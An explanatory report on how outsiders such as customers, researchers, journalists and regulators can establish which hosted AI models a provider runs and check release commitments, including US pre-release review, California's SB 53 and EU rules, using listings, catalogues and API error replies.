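# Checking from outside which AI models a provider has deployed and whether it kept its release commitments

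## How hosted models reach users and what an outsider can see

A hosted AI model runs on servers controlled by the company that built it or by a cloud company working with it. Users send text over the internet and get text back, but they don't get a copy of the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, offer their strongest models only in this way. Both also make promises about how they release these models, for instance that someone outside the company will examine a new model first, or that only approved customers will have it for a while. To check such a promise, an outsider has to find out which models the company is running and who can use them, without direct access to the servers.

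### One request, there and back

A model consists mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good. A snapshot is a version of a model whose weights no longer change. To use a snapshot, a program needs an address to send requests to and a model name to include in them.

An example in Anthropic's documentation from 2025 shows how little this takes. The program sends a short message to an endpoint, the network address at which a hosted model accepts requests. The message contains a secret key that identifies the customer's account, the words "Hello, world", a ceiling on the length of the reply, and a model identifier, the exact string by which a request names a model: claude-sonnet-4-20250514. Anthropic's servers check the key, and a router passes the request to machines that hold a copy of the weights. Anthropic, in *Model IDs and versioning*,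 mentions two further components around the model: safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, and sampling logic, which picks each next piece of text from the candidates that the model has scored. Back comes a greeting, together with a count of the text that went in and out and a field called "model", which repeats the identifier. The customer sees the message that left and the message that returned. Everything between them is out of view. (The same request would fail today, since Anthropic retired that snapshot in June 2026.)

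Some model names always refer to the same snapshot, while others are aliases that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. The name alone doesn't show which kind it is. Until Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2026, claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version. The similar name claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with that generation. OpenAI's gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol. Another alias, chat-latest, follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. A tester who put the same questions to chat-latest on October 6 and October 8 may well have tested two different models.

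A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic warns that changes to the router, the classifiers or the sampling can produce small differences under an unchanged identifier. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and stated that the weights were the same. In September it fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in two GPT-6 models, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An outsider who notices a change in a model's behaviour therefore can't conclude from that alone that the provider has swapped the snapshot.

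A model's name also varies by channel, the route by which it reaches users, such as the developer's own interface, a cloud platform, an app or a reseller. Sonnet 4.5 was claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 on Anthropic's interface and anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0 on Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon serves models from many developers. Google Cloud put an @ sign before the date. A second channel on Amazon's cloud, Claude Platform on AWS, uses Anthropic's own names, according to AWS's *Available models*. Someone who searches one channel using another channel's spelling will miss a model that is there.

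The model that answers a request may also differ from the one requested. Claude Fable 5, a top-end Anthropic model of June 2026, has classifiers that can decline a request, and a customer can ask Anthropic's servers to pass declined requests to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives an example in which claude-opus-4-8 answers a request for claude-fable-5. The reply's model field shows Opus, and a log inside the reply lists both attempts. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send later turns of that conversation directly to Opus. Those replies have no handoff marker, so a careful tester checks the model field every time. App users see a notice and a label instead, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has built support for such fallbacks into its evaluation software.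 An evaluator who ignored them could score two models as one.

But the model field is only text that a server wrote, and any intermediary that handled the request could have edited the reply. The sample reply in Cloudflare's *Claude Sonnet 5*, which documents a gateway that forwards requests to Claude, includes a block of Cloudflare's own metadata beside the usual model field. That addition is harmless, but a dishonest reseller could just as easily write "claude-sonnet-5" into the model field of a reply from another model.

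### From training to withdrawal

Outsiders have no endpoint to query and no listing to read while a model is in training or in internal deployment, when only the company's own staff use it. In outside testing, a few invited customers or reviewers get access, but they may have to keep it confidential. Google Cloud, for example, limits what it calls "early access" to invited testers, may have them sign confidentiality terms, and doesn't guarantee that the product will be released.

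An accidental data leak revealed Anthropic's Mythos to Fortune (2026) in March 2026, during this hidden period, and Anthropic then said it was testing the model. According to The Decoder, the leaked drafts described a plan to start with a small group of early-access customers and then gradually widen access. The name was still undecided, with "Capybara" as an alternative. The public therefore learned that the model existed, and roughly what Anthropic thought of it, while ordinary customers still could not use it.

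Staging, which means registering a model on a channel before customers may use it, usually leaves fainter traces. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6 launching soon* quotes a Reddit user who said that Google's platform handled two unannounced names, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5, differently from made-up ones. On February 4, 2026, *Anthropic "Fennec" leak signals imminent Claude Sonnet 5 launch* (Çıtak, 2026) reported that developers had found the string claude-sonnet-5@20260203 in a misconfigured log. Opus 4.6 reached Google's customers the next day (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Announcing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Vertex AI*). Sonnet 5 seems to have followed almost five months later, on June 30. That date is inferred from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which gives June 30, 2027, as the earliest possible retirement date for Sonnet 5 and lists dates for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 that fall exactly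 a year after their launches.

A name can also appear in a provider's code without a model ever being released under it. In May, Mint's *Why Mythos could be launching sooner than you think?* repeated reports that "claude-mythos-1-preview" had been seen in Anthropic's code. By December, Anthropic's table of models listed claude-mythos-preview and claude-mythos-5, but not claude-mythos-1-preview.

Limited access means that only selected customers or testers can use a model. Mythos publicly entered this stage on April 7, when Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Claude Mythos Preview*, announced a private preview for a select group of Google Cloud customers. Anthropic also included the model in its public documentation, noting in *Models overview* that access was by invitation only, so anyone could learn about the model but almost no one could test it.

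The label on a release is a poor guide to whether access is still limited, so a checker has to read who may apply and who approves applicants. Google Cloud defines general availability as open to all customers, which is close to the ordinary meaning. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, was "now generally available through the trusted-access program". Only organisations that OpenAI has approved can use that programme, so by Google's definition the model was still in limited access.

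On June 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company released two models with the same capabilities under separate identifiers. Fable 5, which has safety classifiers, went to customers at large. Mythos 5, which lacks them, went only to participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos-class capabilities therefore became generally available that day, but the unguarded system that had worried Anthropic in the spring did not. In such a case an identifier refers to a model together with its safeguards, so a promise to restrict "the model" needs to make clear whether it covers the model itself or a particular combination of model and safeguards.

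A model rarely becomes generally available everywhere at once. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to customers of its own interface on September 3. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reported that, seven weeks later, the model was available on Google Cloud by invitation only and not for production use. Access can also vary among users of the same app. When OpenAI brought GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT in July, it left out free users, and in workplaces access could depend on an administrator's settings.

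Providers also withdraw models gradually. Anthropic first marks a model as deprecated, when it still works but has a retirement date, and requests fail once it is retired. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models and as little as two weeks for previews. On Bedrock, a status field described in AWS's *Model lifecycle* shows customers whether a model is Active, Legacy or End-of-Life. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* reports that Legacy status closed the Amazon models it covers to new customers, and that existing customers could lose access after 15 days without use. After a model's official end date, AWS allows for private arrangements with the model's provider, and OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity. Anthropic has committed to keep the weights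 of its retired models.

### Four questions about one model

People who say a model "is out" may mean any of four things: that it exists, that they can use it, that it became available on some date, or that the model answering under its name is really that model. Some of these can be true while others are false, as an invented example shows. A company called Calder finished training Heron 3 in June, and its staff have used it since July. On September 14 the identifier heron-3 behaves as follows.

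| Channel | Who can use heron-3 | Since when | What answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder's own interface | Forty approved companies | September 1 | Heron 3 |
| A cloud platform | Nobody; Calder has registered the name | Not yet | Nothing |
| A reseller | Anyone with a credit card | September 3 | Heron 2, under a false name |

Heron 3 exists, and a journalist with a leaked memo could have reported that in June. Only forty companies and Calder's staff can use it. A customer without approval who tries Calder's interface on September 14 gets an error, but would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't exist. A shopper who buys heron-3 from the reseller and reports that Heron 3 is on general sale is also mistaken, because the reseller sells Heron 2 under that name.

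The date is the hardest to settle, because each answer is correct for a different event: June for the weights, July for internal deployment, September 1 for limited access, and no date for general availability. If Calder had promised an outside review "before release", and the review ended on September 10, whether it kept the promise would depend on which of these counts as the release. Official dates don't always resolve this. Anthropic's interface returns a list of models with a release time for each, but Anthropic's *Models* says the field may hold a placeholder where the date is unknown.

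Whether a channel serves the model it names is a separate question, and it has to be checked on each channel. An approved company that gets a correct answer from Heron 3 on Calder's interface learns nothing from it about the reseller's model, and the same is true in reverse.

### Who is looking

Customers have the most direct but narrowest view. They can send requests and keep the replies, but they see only what the provider allows their own account. On Google's developer forum, Carlos_Rossi_Souto complained in *Request allowlist access for claude-opus-5 (Vertex AI)* of a "not found" reply for Claude Opus 5, although Claude Sonnet 5 worked in the same project and region. The reply could have meant either that the model was missing or that it was not enabled for that project. A usable record of a test therefore includes the account or project, region, channel and time, along with the model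 identifier sent and the model field returned.

Researchers mostly use the same endpoints as customers, but they work more systematically, repeating requests, comparing outputs and using controls. Their work depends on models staying available, because a comparison that nobody ran before a model was shut down may be impossible afterwards. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retiring models. Some researchers get access before customers do, as invited testers, but confidentiality terms may then limit what they can publish.

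Journalists can learn about the stages that no endpoint reveals, because they have leaks and sources and can question the company. Fortune established that Mythos existed without querying the model. But journalists often get drafts or plans, which can change before launch.

Civil-society monitors, meaning non-profit groups that track whether companies do what they said, usually have no privileged access and work from public documents and ordinary user accounts. But a group that saves copies of changelogs and model lists every day can later show what a page contained before the company edited it.

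Regulators can open an ordinary account. Where the law gives them the power, they can also demand internal records, and a government body that has an agreement with a developer may test a model before customers do. Regulators are the only observers on this list who may have a right to see training and internal deployment, and they see only what their mandate covers.

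## Turning a release commitment into a claim that can be checked

Suppose Calder, the invented company from the previous section, did promise an outside review of Heron 3 "before release". Calder and its critics could agree on every date and still disagree about whether it kept the promise, because they could mean different things by "release". More evidence wouldn't settle that, so a checker has to establish what a promise means before looking for evidence.

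A release commitment needs five parts before anyone can check it. The first is the model it covers, including the exact snapshot and the safeguards around it. The second is the event that has to happen, such as an outside body getting access or finishing its tests, or the company publishing a document. The third is the deadline, which usually depends on something else, such as the first sale. The fourth is the list of exceptions, and the fifth is an observation that would prove the claim false. If no outsider could make that observation, only the developer or the reviewer can settle the question, so it is better to find this out at the start.

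### What the executive order contains

The main American text on pre-release review in 2026 is Executive Order 14409, an instruction to federal officials that President Trump signed on June 2. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* attributes the order to the emergence of models that can find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, such as Anthropic's Mythos. An early draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, while the companies wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

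In section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officially published in the Federal Register, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and others 60 days to do two things. First, they were to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Second, they were to work with developers to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to covered models, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

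All these duties fall on officials, and no developer promised anything in the order. Section 3(c) rules out using the order as authority for compulsory licensing or clearance, and under section 5(c) it gives nobody rights to enforce against the government in court. A company therefore can't violate the order by releasing a model that no official has seen. It can only break a promise it made in an agreement or a public statement. The lawyers writing on Mondaq expect that taking part may become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. They may well be right, but such pressure doesn't create a duty that a checker could show the company had breached.

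### Thirty days at most, and before what

Under the order, a developer could give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days". The order sets no minimum, so even an afternoon of access would fit the wording. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) also describes the 30 days as a maximum, not an automatic delay.

Summaries can easily lose this detail. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes "a window of 30 days", which is the length of a period. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says companies share models "up to 30 days before" other partners get them, which makes the 30 days a head start. An outsider who finds only ten days between a submission and a launch has not found a breach under either reading.

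Summaries also differ on when the period ends. According to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), it ends at release to trusted partners. Perkins Coie's *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* describes developers engaging with the government "prior to deployment", and Hürriyet Daily News describes them sharing models "before public release". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) combines both endpoints in the phrase "broader release of such models to trusted partners".

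Under the order, the period ends when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is itself a trusted partner. The next clause describes the partners as having "early access", so the cut-off is the start of limited access, and the public launch may come weeks or months later. Because the cut-off is the planned date, a postponed launch doesn't by itself put a developer outside the wording. The order has no rule for a developer that skips trusted partners and releases to everyone at once. Presumably the period then ends at the public launch, since that is when the partners get the model too.

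Suppose the government had access to Heron 3 from September 3 to September 10, and Calder opens the model to everyone on October 1. The government got the model four weeks before the public launch, but two days after forty companies started using it on September 1. The order counts from the earlier date, so access should have begun between August 2 and August 31 to fit its wording.

Calder could reply that the forty companies are ordinary business customers, not trusted partners. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* observes that the order leaves "trusted partners" undefined. The order also provides for officials to get access to a model, but not for them to finish testing it before launch. They could receive a model the day before its launch and finish their work a month after it, and the developer would still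 have done what the order describes.

### Which models the order covers

Outsiders can't tell whether Heron 3 is a covered model, because both the benchmark and the threshold are classified. Latham & Watkins advises even developers to expect that they will have to ask whether a model is covered. If Calder never submitted Heron 3 and says the model wasn't covered, an outsider can't refute this. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not be covered.

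Cooley contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose classification criteria are public. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and so carries extra duties, unless the provider successfully argues otherwise. Outsiders can't measure how many operations a closed model's training took, but they can estimate the number and compare it with the threshold. The act also instructs the European Commission to publish a list of these models, whereas the American order provides neither a threshold nor a list.

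### What became of the framework

The 60 days ran out on August 1. On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, but the administration wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, could get no details of the metrics or of how officials would report results. The framework is unclassified, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, but the administration didn't publish it. An official said the administration won't necessarily publish something just because it is unclassified, according to the Croatian outlet tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which relays Axios' reporting.

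The text may not have been final. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) describes the document that officials discussed with companies on August 4 as the "current draft". According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had not released it by September 10 or indicated when it might. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, had written to the White House asking for its publication.

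It is harder to establish which companies joined than which attended the August 4 meeting. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft before the deadline, and Fortune reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the meeting. Commenting and attending don't commit a company to anything, and CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say whether they took part. The best evidence of participation comes from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive".

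A checker could restate Altman's remark like this:

> The US government had access to GPT-6 Astra, in the snapshot that OpenAI later sold, before any other outside partner could use it.

Altman's own statement was less specific. He named the model but not a snapshot, and he gave no dates in the remarks CBS News quoted. Proof that a partner had Astra before the government did would refute the restated claim. An outsider might be able to date the partner's access, but only OpenAI or the government could provide the date of the government's access.

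On September 29 of the same year, Trump and several technology executives signed a second voluntary scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is easy to confuse with this one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers of control: technical safeguards inside the company, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. None of these involves the government examining a model before release, so a company can sign the accord and stay out of the order's framework.

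The accord's follow-up shows how a commitment's verb affects whether it can be checked. After a meeting with the signatories, the White House announced that they had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A signatory with no auditor on January 1, 2027 has missed that deadline. But the companies only "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, so a company could miss that date and still have kept its commitment.

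### Testing agreements with CAISI

Some companies also have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. In May 2026 the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed with the same unit, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. These agreements are voluntary, but unlike the executive order, they have developers as parties.

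According to the government's 2024 announcement, the institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their public release. But a company could decide that an update is not major. "Public release" is also a later point than the one in the executive order, since a model that only approved customers can use has arguably not been released publicly. Axios described the purpose of the 2026 agreements as understanding security implications before models "hit the market", but that is a reporter's shorthand and can't be used to fix a date.

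For a company with such an agreement, a fair restatement would be:

> Before any ordinary customer could use this snapshot, CAISI had access to it, with the same safeguards or with fewer.

The exceptions would include minor updates and any model that CAISI chose not to test. The claim includes "with fewer" because evaluators often want to see what a model can do with its classifiers off. The claim would be refuted if CAISI or the company published a date of first access later than the launch, but not if they published nothing, because no known term obliges either side to announce each test. If a reader has the actual agreement, its definitions take precedence over these.

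### Staged release

A promise of staged release is about who can use a model at a given time, and an outsider can test part of it with an ordinary account. A convenient case is Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to participants in Project Glasswing, while other customers got the same capabilities behind Fable 5's safety classifiers. As a claim:

> Until Anthropic announces a change, no account outside the programme gets a reply from Mythos 5 without those classifiers, on any channel.

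The claim's subject has to specify that the classifiers are missing, or every Fable 5 customer would count as a counterexample. The exceptions are Anthropic's own staff, government evaluators, and engineers at cloud companies that host the model. Theft also needs an exception, because if someone breaks in and uses Mythos 5, Anthropic has a security problem but hasn't released the model.

A single reply to an unapproved account would refute the claim, provided the tester can show that it came from Mythos 5. Refusals prove much less, because even a thousand rejected requests show only that those accounts had no access at those times, and another account might have it.

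Release commitments are usually weakest on timing. "We will widen access gradually" has no dates or numbers, so probably only a sudden jump, such as from forty customers to everyone overnight, would contradict it. "Until safeguards are ready" depends on the company's own judgement. A checker can ask the company to name a condition visible from outside, such as keeping access below a stated number of organisations until it has published a particular test result. If the company declines, the checker can accurately record that the promise has no testable end date.

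The leaked drafts of March 2026 described a plan to widen access to Mythos gradually, but Anthropic hadn't published them and was free to change its mind. A checker who treats a leaked plan as a commitment will wrongly report a violation if the provider changes the plan.

Companies' published safety frameworks, which set out how they handle dangerous capabilities, sometimes contain rules that apply only late in a model's release. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a critical capability level could become generally available only after an internal governance body approved the case for its safety. The rule would not have applied to a limited preview, and the approval happens inside the company, so outsiders can't see the meeting or its date.

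### Documents at or before release

A promise to publish a document is the easiest kind to check, because anyone can see whether the document is on the website. The law is also firmest on publication. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

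The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model, counts if it contains all this. Companies may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

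The restated claim is short:

> When this model first became available to a third party for use, its transparency report was already on the developer's website or appeared at the same time.

To refute the claim, a checker needs two records from the same moment, one of the model serving a customer and one of the developer's website without a report. These must be saved copies with timestamps, because a company can upload a report at noon for a model that went on sale at nine, and someone who first visits the page that evening can't tell that the report was late. A gap of a few minutes may only reflect the order in which staff released the model and published the report.

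SB 53 also gives some voluntary promises legal force. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The act doesn't require outside review, only an account of the company's approach to it. But a promise of outside review is enforceable under the act, at least in California, if it appears in the company's framework rather than only in a blog post. A checker's record of a promise therefore needs to include which document it appears in.

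New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, including the requirement for a report at or before deployment. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Repeat violations of the New York law can cost up to $3 million.

In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content by the time they place the model on the European market. Outsiders can check whether the summary was published, but the documentation goes to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, when it asks. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk around the time it enters the market, and outsiders may see at most a summary of that report. "Placing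 on the market" means the first supply of the model for commercial distribution or use in the EU, paid or free, so a launch limited to the United States doesn't trigger these deadlines.

### Updates, new names and internal use

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under that definition, Calder deployed Heron 3 on September 1, when forty companies began to use it, so its transparency report was due that day. If the forty had been testers hired to look for flaws, the report would not have been due yet. Whether a "private preview" counts as deployment therefore depends on the main purpose of the access.

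Internal use doesn't count as deployment in this sense, so Calder's staff could work with Heron 3 all summer without a public report. Large developers must still cover the risks of internal use in their safety frameworks. They also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, but those summaries are not public. The executive order's window likewise depends on release to other partners. The EU exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that they aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework went further and required safeguards during development for models with "Critical" capabilities, the most dangerous category, but an outsider can't observe whether a company keeps that rule.

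SB 53 requires a report when a model is "new" or "substantially modified", but it contains no general test for the second phrase. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need another report. The checker should look up that criterion before accusing the company of skipping a report, and should note if the criterion is so vague that no update could meet it.

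Some cases are still fairly clear. When OpenAI made GPT-5.2 faster without changing the weights, it had no new model to document. A renamed snapshot with the same weights and safeguards isn't a new model either. The reverse case, in which a provider retrains a model and serves it under an old alias, is easier to miss because the name stays the same even though the model may have changed substantially. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ in their safeguards, are harder to classify. For a promise about dangerous uses, a checker should treat them separately, because removing the classifiers changes what a customer can do.

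Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the same facts can lead to a different answer, because everything a provider builds from one large initial training run counts as a single model throughout its lifetime. Two snapshots with different names and dates could therefore count as one placing on the market, and the provider would have to update its existing documents instead of writing new ones. Outsiders usually don't know which snapshots share a training run, so they can't always tell whether a European launch was the model's first.

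Companies have tried more exact thresholds. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an earlier version from May 2025, required a new full assessment once a model showed a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or once six months of further fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. These thresholds are much more precise than "substantially modified", but they don't help someone outside the company, who can measure neither quantity.

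### The commitments side by side

| Commitment | Binding or voluntary | Event that starts the clock | What an outsider would have to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access under EO 14409 | Voluntary; the order instructs officials only | Planned release to other trusted partners; access comes up to 30 days before | That the model is covered, and that partners had it before the government did. The first is classified, and the date of government access is not public |
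| CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary | Release as the agreement defines it; "public release" in the 2024 announcement | A launch date earlier than CAISI's first access, which only CAISI or the company can date |
| White House Accord: external auditor | Voluntary | None; the date is fixed at December 31, 2026 | That a signatory had hired no auditor by then |
| Staged release, such as Mythos 5 | Voluntary, but enforceable in California if it is in a large developer's published framework | Start of limited access; often no stated end | An authentic reply from the restricted model to an unapproved account |
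| SB 53 transparency report | Binding | First availability to a third party for use, other than for development or evaluation | The model in use by a customer while the developer's website has no report |
| RAISE Act transparency report | Binding from January 1, 2027 | Deployment, much as in California | The same as for SB 53 |
| EU summary of training content | Binding | First commercial supply in the EU, paid or free | The model on offer in the EU with no public summary |
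| EU code of practice: model report | Voluntary code, which helps signatories to show that they meet binding duties | First commercial supply in the EU | Whether the AI Office received the report, which the AI Office or the company would have to confirm |

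## Finding which models exist: listings, documentation and error replies

To show that Calder sold Heron 3 without publishing its transparency report, a checker must first establish that Heron 3 exists and which channels offer it. The evidence ranges from a page on Calder's website to an error message from a cloud platform. The web page is stronger evidence because Calder wrote it for customers to rely on. An error message is weaker because it comes from software designed for other purposes, and the same message can have several causes.

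### What providers publish

A provider's public list of models is the best evidence that a model exists, and anyone can read it. A launch announcement usually includes who can use the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, the model became available everywhere on the day of the announcement, under the identifier claude-sonnet-5, and became the default on the Free and Pro plans. Cloud companies offer a partial cross-check. Amazon keeps a dated log of the Claude models it has added, which lists Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, Sonnet 4.6 on February 17 and Sonnet 5 on June 30. Amazon gets these models from Anthropic, so its log isn't independent evidence, but an error on one company's page probably won't appear on the other's.

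A provider may list a model that the reader can't use. Google Cloud deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 on August 20, 2025, and set its shutdown for February 19, 2026. Between those dates, only existing customers could use it, according to Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*.

Absence from a public list is weak evidence, since models in internal deployment or outside testing don't normally appear there.

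Pages also change after publication. Anthropic has edited its Sonnet 5 announcement at least twice, replacing a benchmark chart on June 30 and changing the prices throughout the text on August 10, after it dropped a planned increase. It logged both edits. Without the log, someone reading the post in September could not have told from the page that it had changed.

### Lists that depend on the account

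A program can also request a list of models from an endpoint. Anthropic's *List Models* describes a request that returns the available models, most recently released first. By default the reply covers active and deprecated models, so a tester who wants retired ones has to request them. Anthropic's documentation also describes a request that looks up a single model by identifier or alias. Two names that each return an entry may therefore refer to the same model, so counting names can overcount models.

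These lists are more current than most web pages, but they show only what one customer can use. Each Anthropic API key belongs to a workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. Kindo, which resells access to models from several developers, shows customers only the models their organisation has permission to use, according to its *Model catalog*. Two people who run the same request on the same afternoon can therefore get different but correct lists.

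The software company Verdent ran such a check on Anthropic's interface in February 2026, when rumours of Sonnet 5 were circulating. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5: Release Tracker* reports that the leaked identifier wasn't on the list. That was good evidence that Verdent's account couldn't use Sonnet 5 there, but almost no evidence about whether the model existed, because the list would have looked the same whether Sonnet 5 was finished, half-trained or nonexistent.

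### Cloud catalogues and quotas

Cloud catalogues contain more detail. Amazon Bedrock returns a separate catalogue for each region (a group of data centres in one area). According to AWS's *ListFoundationModels*, an entry has a status and fields for the start of the model's life, its move to Legacy status, a period of extended access and the end of its life. Any customer with the right permissions can request the catalogue without running a model.

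But the catalogue covers only part of Bedrock. AWS's *Get list of models* explains that Bedrock has two endpoints, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle, each with its own list. The runtime list also includes identifiers that are missing from AWS's main tables because they are deprecated or because AWS keeps them so that older programs still work. An unfamiliar identifier in the catalogue may therefore belong to an old model rather than a new one.

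Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows how far a catalogue and the endpoints can disagree. The Japanese cloud consultancy tested the model on July 1, 2026, the day the model returned after US export controls had forced a suspension of about three weeks. The catalogue listed it as ACTIVE in five regions. A request through bedrock-runtime in Virginia, using a name that routes to American data centres, got a normal reply.

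Requests using the worldwide version of the name failed, with a server error from Virginia and an error about the account's data-retention setting from Tokyo. On bedrock-mantle, Classmethod tried four spellings across the five regions, and every request returned a 404 saying the model "does not exist". Someone who had tested only that endpoint would have reported that Amazon hadn't restored Fable 5, although other customers were using it that day.

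AWS's *get_foundation_model_availability* checks whether an account can use a particular model, reporting separately on the agreement for the model, the account's authorisation, its entitlement and the region. Passing all four checks doesn't guarantee that the model will work. In the forum thread *Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock returns AccessDeniedException at runtime despite AUTHORIZED/AVAILABLE entitlement*, a customer passed all four and still couldn't use Opus 4.8 for several hours, although Opus 4.6 worked. The accepted explanation was that AWS had not yet raised a usage quota above zero, which is plausible, but nobody in the thread confirmed it.

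A quota limits how many requests, or how much text, a customer can send in a given time. Quota pages sometimes include model names, so they can reveal that a platform is preparing to offer a model. How much they reveal depends on how the platform groups its quotas. In *Anthropic Claude quotas stuck at 0*, a Google Cloud customer lists quotas for whole families, such as anthropic-claude-sonnet and anthropic-claude-fable. With this grouping, a new family could add an entry before launch, but a new Sonnet would not, because it would share the existing Sonnet quota.

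### Names in app code

Anyone who installs an app can read the parts of it that run on their own machine, and these sometimes contain the names of unannounced models. This is weaker evidence than a catalogue entry because it shows only that someone put the name in the app. The name may be a working title, a placeholder for a test or, as perhaps with "claude-mythos-1-preview", a reference to a plan that the company later dropped.

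Apps can also make a released model look unavailable. In *Bedrock – Fable 5: Unable to reach the model provider*, a user of the coding app Cursor couldn't reach Fable 5 through Bedrock. A reply from Cursor's side said the model wasn't on Bedrock yet. A user answered that direct calls to Bedrock worked, and Amazon's log shows that the model arrived on June 9, its launch day. The error had come from Cursor's software, so it didn't show whether Bedrock had the model.

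### How a server arrives at an error

Web servers begin each reply with a three-digit status code. The code 200 means that the request succeeded, 400 that the server considers the request faulty, 403 that the server refused it, 404 that the server found nothing under the requested name, and 429 that the customer has sent too many requests or used up an allowance. These categories are broad, and each provider decides which code to return for each kind of failure.

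Suppose an ordinary customer asks for heron-3 on the cloud platform where Calder has registered the name but nobody can use it yet. The platform's software might handle the request like this:

1. It identifies the account from the key.
2. It looks for a record of the name heron-3.
3. It checks whether this account may use the model.
4. It checks whether the account has any quota left.
5. It passes the request to the machines that run the model.

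A request for an invented name stops at step 2 and returns 404, while the request for heron-3 stops at step 3 and returns 403. The customer can't use either name, but the different codes show that the platform has a record of heron-3.

A service may look up a model's record before it checks permission because the list of approved companies is stored in that record. The software would have to find the record for heron-3, for example, before it could read which companies may use it. This order also helps ordinary customers, because someone who mistypes a model's name learns that the name is wrong.

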